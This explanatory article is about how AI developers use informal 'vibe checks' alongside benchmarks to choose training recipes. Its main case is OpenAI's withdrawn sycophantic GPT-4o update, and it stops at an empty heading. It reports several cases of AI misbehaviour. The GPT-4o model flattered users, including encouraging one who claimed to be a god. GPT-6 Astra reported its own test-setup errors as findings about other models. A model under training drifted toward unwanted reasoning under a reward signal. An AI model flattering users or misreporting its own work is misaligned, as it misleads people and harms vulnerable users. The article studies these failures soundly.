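# Researchers' informal vibe checks as a selection criterion for AI training recipes

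## How a training recipe is chosen and where benchmarks stop deciding

In AI development, a vibe check is an informal judgement of a new model by people who interact with it freely, without a fixed test set or scoring rule. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) train several versions before each release and have to pick one. They narrow the choice largely with standardised tests, called benchmarks. When the remaining versions score about the same, or one scores higher on some tests and lower on others, the choice depends partly on the opinions of people who have used them.

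### From raw text to a candidate

Training has two broad phases. In the first, pre-training, a developer feeds a neural network a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make it better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model continues text well but is awkward to use. To get an answer, testers usually have to show it several solved questions so that it continues the pattern.

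Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In one part, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers so that it produces similar ones. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward signal may come from a program that checks a maths answer, or from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. During post-training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test any of them as if it were the finished model.

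A training recipe is the full set of choices that produces a model: the data mixture, the reward signals and their weights, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update), and the order of the stages. A candidate is a trained model or checkpoint that the developer is considering releasing or building on.

Training recipes used to be short. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on post-training at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), review their history in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an episode of Lambert's podcast, Interconnects. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, had three steps: human-written examples, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. By 2026 Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Nvidia were training separate specialists for maths, coding and other domains (more than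 ten for DeepSeek V4), then training one general model to imitate, word by word, whichever specialist fits the task. They do this partly because mixing maths, code and agent training in a single run eventually improves one ability at the expense of another. These trade-offs make it hard to choose a recipe.

### One release cycle

A cycle typically starts with teams testing many small changes separately. One team swaps in new coding problems, another raises the weight of a reward signal, and each trains a model, often a small one, with only its own change. Teams work this way because changing too much at once can make a recipe too complex to work, which Timbers has seen happen repeatedly. This stage uses most of the compute. According to Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, from a textbook on post-training, developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few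 training runs. For Tülu 3, a recipe Ai2 published in November 2024, the team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models.

Next, the developer combines the promising changes into candidates. Each candidate needs its own testing because the gains from separate changes do not simply add up. Nvidia's engineers, for example, found while working on Nemotron 3 Ultra that specialist models from substantially different training pipelines merged badly. They ran into this problem because they had developed the specialists and the general model in parallel.

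Automated tests then filter the candidates. In *Lecture 12* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers tune their models on roughly 50 prioritised evaluations and publish results for only some of them. Staff and outside testers try the remaining candidates by hand, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a candidate, and the developer compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The company then ships the candidate, drops it or reworks the recipe. Lambert tells students that every training decision, including which checkpoint ships, rests on benchmark numbers, though the same lecture also includes human A/B tests for whatever benchmarks cannot measure.

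Taste can influence even the heavily measured stages. Timbers suspects that some recent changes in recipes came more from fashion than from rigorous ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient at a time. For instance, reinforcement learning on human preferences had gone out of style when Nvidia's paper on Nemotron 3 Super reported large gains from it. Timbers also points to two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, whose developers both vary the randomness of the model's outputs on a schedule during training, though one team insists on lowering it over time and the other on raising it.

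### What the next model inherits

A winning recipe also shapes models trained after the release it was chosen for. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training and used the best models from each round to seed the next. DeepSeek first trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, then used its outputs as raw material for the worked examples that began its successor's training. Ai2 got from Tülu 3 to its OLMo 2 model in about a month because, as Lambert put it in the Interconnects conversation, "We just applied the recipe."

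Reusing a recipe can also hold a team back. For OLMo 3, a year later, Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding it along DeepSeek's lines. Lambert considers Ai2's approach simpler but with lower potential performance. Lambert expects recipes to keep their current general shape for years, since a team with a working recipe can adjust each part but would find it hard to start over.

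Models also inherit from other companies' models. The worked examples for OLMo 3 came largely from the outputs of Qwen and DeepSeek models. If a candidate is chosen partly for some habit, such as giving long and confident answers, its outputs can carry that habit into the next model's training data. If the developer also keeps the same reward signals, they reinforce the habit, so small preferences in choosing a candidate can add up over generations of models.

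### Scores too close to separate

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high, or so close together, that it no longer separates them. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. A better successor could gain at most two points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and none on ExploitBench.

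The practical maximum score on a benchmark is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. Lambert puts it at 90 to 95% for most tests. For example, the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, gives "oganesson" as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but chemists predict that this synthetic element is a reactive solid.

Scores below the ceiling are still noisy. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time it takes the same test. During work on OLMo 3, Lambert and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and recorded the standard deviation (σ), roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. If two candidates each take a test once, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is √2 × σ. Chance alone would produce a gap larger than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, only one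 time in twenty. The last column applies that formula to Lambert's figures.

| Benchmark | What it tests | σ, in points | Gap needed with one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| AlpacaEval | open-ended chat | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.22 | 0.6 |

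The least noisy tests here, MATH and MMLU, are old, and models already score near the maximum on them. On GPQA, two candidates three points apart may well be equally good. Averaging over k runs divides the noise by √k, but establishing a one-point difference on GPQA would still take about 17 runs per candidate. That is affordable for multiple-choice questions but much less so for agentic tests, in which a model works for hours with software tools. A thorough run of a modern suite can cost more than $100,000, and Lambert suspects that agentic tests are also noisier. If a developer used 50 tests to compare two identical candidates, two or three of the tests would show a gap that counts as real by the one-in-twenty standard.

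The noise described so far comes from scoring a fixed model. Training the same recipe again from a different random starting point adds more noise, and a developer judging whether one recipe is better than another has to allow for both.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, is less pessimistic about benchmarks. Most now saturate within months, but GPQA, released at the end of 2023, lasted about two years, and Burnham argues that more capable models give testers more to find out. His argument seems right for comparing models a year apart, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing between two candidates from the same month whose recipes differ in a few components.

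### Rankings that depend on the test

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down one version of the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, and its mathematics score of 170 is a record. On software engineering, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Which model ranks higher overall therefore depends on how much maths the index contains.

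An index can also rank models without showing whether their work is good enough to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models did tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and were marked against the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, and Epoch would have sent back every piece of work for revision or discarded it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

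The successors came a month later. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the employee standard.

Those tasks come from a single organisation with its own idea of good work, and other testers choose differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. Epoch's graders follow a rubric, so their hand grading is not a vibe check, but it shows that people who look closely at finished work can find serious faults in models at the top of an index.

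If the ranking depends on the test, somebody has to decide which tests count. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers named when announcing 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on the story they were telling. The study covers public announcements, and a company's internal test suite is probably larger and more stable. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that the industry has an agreed standard that a developer could apply. Some benchmarks also have flaws. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight, verified one, judged three flawed and lacked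 the information to rule on the other four.

### Choosing by use

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both aimed at programmers. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) recounts that Lambert barely looked at the benchmark scores and found the differences that mattered to Lambert by working with both models for several days. When asked to tidy up a set of code changes and submit them, Codex could skip files or put things in odd places, while Opus's work generally fit the purpose of the task. Codex seemed slightly better at finding bugs. Several of Lambert's most trusted friends had great confidence in Codex, but Lambert could not get the benefit they described.

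Impressions can also differ, and a shared impression can quickly become outdated. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, people generally felt that Google had retaken the lead. Within about two months, Lambert judged that Gemini had effectively no impact at the frontier of coding agents, the area Lambert thought most likely to see dramatic progress.

Developers still act on such impressions, making how a model feels to use a goal for the next recipe. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceding that the GPT-6.2 models, though very smart, need more work to be "nice to work with", and promising to make that a priority for upcoming releases.

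Human impressions act as a selection criterion when they decide which candidates and recipes developers keep and build on. A person trying out a model might notice early signs of how it will behave after months of real use, which would give the process a foresight that natural selection lacks. Or they might mostly reward whichever candidate is the most impressive, agreeable or fluent in the first hour.

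## What counts as a vibe check and how laboratories use it

Most chatbot users have at some point tried a new chatbot for ten minutes and formed an opinion of it. A developer's vibe check is much the same, but the developer's opinion can affect what millions of other people get to use.

### Two definitions

OpenAI described its practice in May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), internal experts spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch. They look for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, and they try to get a feel for whether the model comes across as helpful and respectful. These experts are experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI says the job also involves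 "an element of judgment and taste", and it mentions no procedure for turning the Model Spec into a score.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, define the practice more formally. In their definition, people vibe-test a model by interacting with it and adapting both what they ask and how they judge the answers. The researchers list seven ways in which the questions vary, such as how vague a request is and how strictly it limits the format. They also list eleven aspects of the judging, including clarity, tone, reliability and whether the output fits the person's work. Both lists draw on a survey and on 40 public comparisons of models that the researchers found on YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. (They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro help label the comparisons, and they chose those two models by vibe-testing.)

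In one example, a reviewer asked two models to explain an idea to a non-technical reader in terms of cooking, then read the answers side by side. Another person might have asked for exactly three analogies, or left the audience unspecified to see which one the models would write for. Two people who both care about clarity can still disagree about which of the two answers is clearer.

When a developer is choosing between candidates, a test counts as a vibe check if the tester is free to base the next question on the last answer and to mark the model down for faults that nobody listed in advance. If the tester can do neither, the test is a benchmark graded by a person.

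The people in the study by Itzhak and colleagues judge models for their own use, while OpenAI's testers judge them on behalf of other people. A programmer who finds that a model does not suit their way of working is right almost by definition. OpenAI's testers can be wrong, because they may like a model that most users would find tiresome, or dislike one that most users would like. Even good evidence that vibe-testing helps people choose tools for themselves would therefore not show that it helps a company choose one model for everybody.

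### What users say they test

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 unpaid volunteers, recruited through public posts aimed at a technical audience on social media, including X and Reddit. About 47% called themselves experts in AI or machine learning, another 47% had other technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools every day.

In this group, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. That figure is a poor guide to how common the practice is among users in general, because the questionnaire was titled "Vibe-Testing AI Systems" and people who already did it had more reason to respond. The questionnaire also defined vibe-testing very broadly, to include noticing, even unconsciously, whether a model felt good to work with. Under that definition, any regular user of AI would be expected to answer yes, but two people answered no.

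The researchers also asked whether a model had ever felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. Of the 44 people who answered, 38 (86%) said yes, though a single such experience is enough for a yes. When the same people rated, on a seven-point scale, how closely their impressions generally matched published results, half chose a point above the middle and 23% chose a point below it. These respondents seem to find benchmarks roughly right most of the time but remember exceptions.

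Most of them (61%) thought benchmarks were a poor measure of fit with their own workflow. Fewer said the same of style, tone or personality (41%), the handling of vague requests (34%), consistency (32%), trustworthiness (27%) and clarity (27%).

Vibe-testers say they care more about whether a response is correct than about its manner. When asked what mattered most in a response, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 33% tone or style. Their methods fit that answer. In a typical session, 73% tried tasks from their own work and 65% compared the outputs of different models, while 49% checked tone or personality. The survey cannot show how often they were right when they thought an answer was correct.

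### Other ways of putting people in the loop

Developers use human judgement in several other ways, and accounts of model testing often conflate them. The table distinguishes these uses by who judges, what they judge, what rule they follow and what effect their judgement has.

| Method | Who judges | On what tasks | By what rule | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe check | staff, sometimes invited outsiders | whatever they think of trying | their own judgement | anything from advice to a veto |
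| Dogfooding | staff | their real work | whether the model helps or causes trouble | usually advice, though serious trouble can stop use |
| Red teaming | internal and external specialists | attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | whether the model gives way | can block a launch |
| Paid preference labelling | hired workers | prompts and answers that the developer assigns | written guidelines | trains the model, usually through a reward signal |
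| A/B test | randomly chosen users | whatever they came to do | average ratings and usage | can decide between finalists |
| Public leaderboard | visitors to a website | their own prompts | votes between two unnamed models | early feedback and publicity |

Dogfooding, in which staff use a model for their own work, is the practice most similar to a vibe check, and the same employee may do both. But a person doing real work needs the result. An employee who has to send a spreadsheet to someone will probably check the formulas, while a tester who only asked for a sample need not. Google's staff used Gemini 3.5 Flash heavily before its release in May 2026, according to Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini models, in Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited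 use by staff exposed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access to the model while it built new tests.

Users in an A/B test mostly want to get something done, and their behaviour reflects problems a tester might tolerate. Doshi says that when Google makes a model slower, the results of its live experiments in Search and the Gemini app get worse, even if the answers are much better. A tester comparing the quality of two answers could easily prefer a version that ordinary users would find too slow.

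A public leaderboard gives judges almost as much freedom as a vibe check does. On LMArena, visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Google's teams often enter unfinished models under codenames to get early feedback, according to the company's *How Nano Banana got its name*. But the ranking is based only on visitors' votes, whereas an in-house tester can tell the training team that a model keeps apologising or gets worse after the tenth message, so the team can investigate.

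Paid preference labelling happens earlier in the process than the other methods. Labellers' choices train the reward model, so they affect every answer the finished candidate gives. A vibe check on a finished candidate does not change its weights and affects only what the developer does next.

### Cases near the boundary

In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 39% of respondents kept a private set of questions for new models, and 18% had a "golden prompt", a single test they always rely on for a quick verdict. Trying out favourite prompts is still a vibe check as long as the tester can ask follow-up questions and judge the answers as they see fit. But a researcher who always asks the same twenty questions and counts the right answers has instead built a small private benchmark.

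About half of the respondents improvised their tests, 35% had a partly consistent set, and only 10% had a consistent one. Some repetition helps, because a tester who knows how the last five models handled a question will notice a change. But a set that never varies tends to expose the same few kinds of fault.

Scoring by hand against a fixed rubric, as Epoch AI's graders do, does not count as a vibe check under this definition. One practice from Google DeepMind's work on its image model Nano Banana is harder to classify. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Google’s Nano Banana Achieved Breakthrough Character Consistency*, the product lead Nicole Brichtova and the engineering lead Hansa Srinivasan explain that people are bad at judging whether a generated picture looks like somebody they do not know, so team members check pictures of their own faces. This is a formal human evaluation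 with unusual inputs, because everyone answers the same question about whether the picture looks like them. Brichtova calls the informal part, in which various people look at the model's results, "eyeballing".

An executive's reaction to a demonstration counts as a vibe check only if the executive types the requests. Executives who do this have unusual power to act on the result. Google's executives and in-house artists play with unfinished image models, which Brichtova values partly because a benchmark gain of 10% does not convey why a model is exciting. The sessions therefore help people explain the model's appeal, which is useful for launching it but is not necessarily a reason to choose it over another candidate.

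An executive who watches a presenter run prepared prompts has not tested the model. Brichtova's experience during development shows how different watching and testing can be. She asked the model for a picture of herself on a red carpet and was thrilled because it looked like her, unlike the pictures from earlier models. Colleagues who saw the picture were unmoved, and saw the point only after a couple of weeks, when they had tried the model with their own photographs. Her demonstration made the model look worse than it was, although a presenter who picks the examples would normally be expected to make it look better.

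Demonstrations once carried a lot of weight at OpenAI. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed Nick Turley, who joined the company in 2022 and now runs ChatGPT. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot, a decision Turley said was controversial at the time. The reporters paraphrase him as saying that what mattered previously was whether researchers' demonstrations, such as the image generator DALL-E, were impressive. He recalled people asking why it would matter whether anyone used the thing.

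By April 2025, the share of users who came back every day or every week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Usage metrics like this replaced, at least in part, the reaction of an audience that might never use the model, rather than a purely technical standard.

### Finding bugs and deciding what to try next

Developers use vibe checks to find bugs, stop a launch, choose between finalists and get ideas for the next recipe. Some of these uses require much more trust in the tester than others.

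Finding a bug is the least demanding use of a vibe check. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open language models, gives an example in *The Smol Training Playbook*, its guide to training them. While building a small model called SmolLM3, the team trained an early version whose benchmark scores looked fine. But when they tried talking to it, it consistently ignored the system message, the text that sets a model's role before a conversation starts, even when that message told it to talk like a pirate.

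The team traced the problem to their own code, which had blanked the custom instructions in every training example. The damage was worst in a collection of role-playing conversations that supplied nearly two thirds of the examples in the mixture. Those conversations kept the characters' lines but lost the instructions explaining who the characters were, so the model tended to switch character at random. Fixing the bug did not change the benchmark scores.

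One odd answer led the team to open the data, where anyone could confirm the fault without trusting the testers' taste. Hugging Face turned the episode into a rule: "Always vibe-test your models, even if the evals look fine." The guide adds that this will turn up subtle bugs in the training data more often than not. The team based that estimate on experience, not a count. It also concerns an early stage of work, when a training run took between 30 and 90 minutes and mistakes were easy to correct.

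A vibe check also led Hugging Face to create a new dataset. For an earlier model, SmolLM, the team had picked a training dataset called WebInstruct, which looked great on paper, but in hands-on tests the model answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations. The team concluded that the data was too scientific and created a set of everyday conversations to supplement it, which Hugging Face calls crucial for giving small models basic chat skills. The main version of this set contributed only 2,260 conversations, or 2.3% of the examples, to the first mixture for SmolLM3.

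This kind of suggestion needs more trust than a bug report. The testers could see that equations were the wrong response to a greeting, but their remedy was a guess, and the team had to train another model to test it. Personal interest can also decide which faults get attention. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brichtova says that many of Nano Banana's improvements come from one team member's obsession with a particular problem. Text inside images, for example, keeps getting better because somebody on the team cares about it that much.

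### Stopping a launch

A veto is more demanding, because the company may have to give up a model that looks better by every measure it has. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers could object to a launch but not block it, and the company released a GPT-4o update despite their objections, then soon withdrew it. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

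Afterwards OpenAI promised to count hallucination, deception, reliability and personality among the problems that could block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned, in some cases, to add an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model early and comment on it directly. These commitments make informal judgement an official part of the launch decision. However, OpenAI did not say in the post how many testers would have to object, how strongly, or who would weigh their objections against the metrics, so it is hard to tell how much power the testers gained.

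Accounts also differ on when the vibe check happens. OpenAI's post lists hands-on testing before A/B tests, which the company runs once it believes a model is likely to be an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees with the Times, give a different order for the April update. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A/B tests then produced a favourite, and Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its vibe check only after that.

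Both accounts can be true if testers look at candidates more than once. But testers are in a weak position when they check late. If they object to one of five candidates before the A/B test, the company loses little by dropping it and continuing with the other four. If they object to the winner after the test, they are asking the company to give up a measured gain because of a concern that it hasn't measured.

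### Choosing between finalists

By that account, OpenAI's users chose between the final candidates and its testers commented on the result. A much smaller project wrote a rule in advance for making the choice, but ended up leaving it to one person.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes the training of an open language model built mainly for Tamil. Before their pilot runs, the developers wrote down a rule for picking the checkpoint. An eligible checkpoint had to score within one point of an earlier checkpoint on translation in both directions, use software tools at least as well, and give no bad answers to questions about its identity or about users in crisis. The team would then take the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best chat score.

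No checkpoint qualified. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed only one item, in which a user falsely claimed that the model had earlier said it was Gemma, a Google model, and the model went along with it. The developers waived that item and made step 700 the finalist. It beat the earlier checkpoint on automatic checks, with 16 exact tool calls against 14 and slightly higher translation scores. But when people read its answers, they found that some old failures had gone and new ones had appeared. The first author then chose which checkpoint to release.

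The developers report all this openly, including that the released model still fails the item they waived. Their rule was useful because it narrowed a long series of checkpoints to one finalist and made the exception visible. But it provided no way to determine whether the new failures were worse than the old ones, so somebody had to decide. In a large company, that decision might involve dozens of people and many more tests, which would spread the responsibility but still require judgement.

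### What companies disclose

Google's *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025) advertises a conversation in which Doshi explains how the company tests models for overall "vibes". The episode's contents list, in Google's *Launching Gemini 2.5*, includes a three-minute chapter called "Academic evals vs. vibe checks". These sources and the interviews about Nano Banana and Gemini 3.5 Flash show that Google's staff try models informally before release and share their impressions inside the company, but not that anyone's impression has stopped a Gemini model or decided between two candidates.

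Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, works on fine-tuning Claude, including the design of its character and personality, according to the host's introduction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Someone in that job presumably forms strong views about how a candidate model comes across and can act on them during training, though this doesn't show whether those views could delay a release. Some system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, also include staff impressions, but by then the developer has already made its choice.

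The open projects therefore offer the clearest evidence about particular decisions, although their teams are small and their commercial stakes are low. They don't show how Meta, xAI or the big Chinese laboratories use vibe checks. Published examples also lean towards checks that found something, because teams have little reason to write about checks that changed nothing. OpenAI's account from May 2025 is more specific than Google's about who does the testing and what they look for, but it doesn't give the number of testers, the hours they spend with each candidate or the number of launches they have stopped.

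## What hands-on testing has caught that measurements missed

The best-documented case of testers doubting a model that had scored well is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

### The update OpenAI called HH

The update combined several changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher training data and user feedback. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial when its staff tested it alone.

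Those clicks contain real information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. In reinforcement learning, an answer's total score combines several reward signals, each with its own weight, so a new signal reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.)

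A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the developer adds the thumbs signal with weight w, the frank answer's lead of 0.3 shrinks by 0.5w, so the flattering answer scores higher overall whenever w is above 0.6. Training then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated afterwards reached the same diagnosis, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

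Staff used the name HH for the version that won the A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Then the Model Behavior team tried it, and a member said it felt off. HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

None of the tests OpenAI ran before launches tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' impressions against generally good results on its automated tests of behaviour and a successful A/B test. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

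The release began on 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April describe the model as more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. This may describe the eagerness that had bothered the testers in more favourable terms.

Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model enthusiastically encouraged them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system message to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about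 24 hours.

The testers were right by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It is less clear that they predicted what most users would like. Users in the A/B test had preferred HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated it as OpenAI's most vocal users. In a Reddit Q&A after the withdrawal, Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, acknowledged that some people had enjoyed the model's outgoing personality while others found it off-putting, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

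Kelsey Piper, a journalist Nolan quotes, guessed that users prefer flattering answers in a side-by-side comparison but hate flattery when it is everywhere. This would explain why people picked HH's answers in a short trial, but it doesn't explain as well why they also came back to HH more often.

### Whether the testers named the problem

The two main accounts disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

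Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI says in the same post that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The channel might have been part of that discussion, while the testers' comments on HH were mostly about tone. The reporters mention the channel after describing the vibe check and before describing the launch, but they don't give a date.

Neither source is neutral. OpenAI wrote its account within about a week of the launch and could consult its own records, but a vague warning makes its decision to launch look more reasonable. The account of the Slack channel appeared in November, when the failure was well known and the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. People often remember their doubts about something that later failed as clearer than they were.

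The disagreement matters because a complaint that a model feels off is hard to act on. Managers can't easily compare it with an A/B result, and the training team doesn't know what to change. A complaint that the model flatters people is easier to test, for example by giving it a hundred bad business plans and counting how many it praises. If OpenAI's version is right, the testers detected a fault without identifying it, but if the employees' version is right, the company had a specific hypothesis before launch that it could have tested in a day or so.

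In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the vibe check or the testers' doubts. It disclosed the doubts a few days later in the longer post.

### The version OpenAI restored

The earlier version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. It was also too flattering, according to Altman. Before the withdrawal was complete, he wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. The release notes list two updates in the preceding weeks, HH on 25 April and another on 27 March, which must be GG.

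Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's first statement described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", which was presumably true compared with HH.

There were signs of trouble with GPT-4o before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that on 25 April Altman agreed with a user who said the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". HH had started reaching users only the day before, so "lately" probably referred at least partly to GG.

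GG's early testers apparently liked it. According to the release notes for 27 March, they thought the model understood the intent behind their prompts better, especially in creative and collaborative work, and found its answers slightly clearer and less cluttered with emojis. Public voting did not expose the flattery either. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that the new version had just reached second place on the LM Arena leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5.

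OpenAI does not say whether these early testers included anyone from Model Behavior, so different people may have doubted HH in April and approved of GG in March. Still, neither hands-on testing nor measurement kept GG from becoming the default model.

One likely reason is that its flattery was milder. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued at the time that people were complaining only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Stewart expected later models to flatter more skilfully and so be harder to catch. Testers may also judge a candidate mainly against the model it would replace. Small increases in flattery could then pass one at a time, even if testers would reject the combined increase.

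In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The reporters don't break the cases down by model version, so it's unclear how much harm GG's flattery did, or how much a stricter check in March would have prevented.

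### A fault outside the test suite

When the team at Hugging Face tested SmolLM3 by hand, the model would not talk like a pirate. This led them directly to a bug that had blanked the custom instructions in its training data.

The team was comparing three data mixtures at the time, mainly to see whether the model could learn two modes, one for answering directly and one for reasoning at length first. The tests, which included IFEval and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, accurately measured the abilities they covered. Repairing the data did not change the scores, so none of the tests seems to have depended on a role set in the system message.

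After the bug deleted an example's instructions, the software inserted SmolLM3's default system message, which introduces the model as a helpful assistant named SmolLM. One training conversation had originally instructed the assistant to act as a "vampire technologist". The model saw only the default message, followed by a user asking for help with an iPhone and the assistant replying as a vampire. The role-playing collection contained about 61,000 such examples. Because the system message didn't indicate which character would speak in any of them, training on them would be expected to teach a model to ignore it.

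In the same project, the team found another fault by measurement. They knew from earlier work that a model trained only on single-turn reasoning problems does badly in longer conversations, so they built a test based on one from the developers of Qwen. It inserted commands at random points in a conversation to turn long reasoning on or off, and a program checked whether the model obeyed. The early model failed badly after the first turn, and the team made a new dataset that largely fixed the problem.

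A person playing with the model might have noticed the same failure in that case, but a program could check for it in every later version with little effort. Free exploration is more useful for finding faults nobody has thought of yet. The pirate request, for example, was not part of any plan to check the data-processing code.

After SmolLM3's release, the team used reinforcement learning on maths problems to improve the model's direct mode, which is supposed to answer without reasoning at length. The reward and benchmark results rose, but so did the length of the answers, a sign that the model's behaviour was changing. When the team read the answers, they found that the model had begun to reason at length in this mode, stopping to double-check its own unit conversions.

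### Counting goblins

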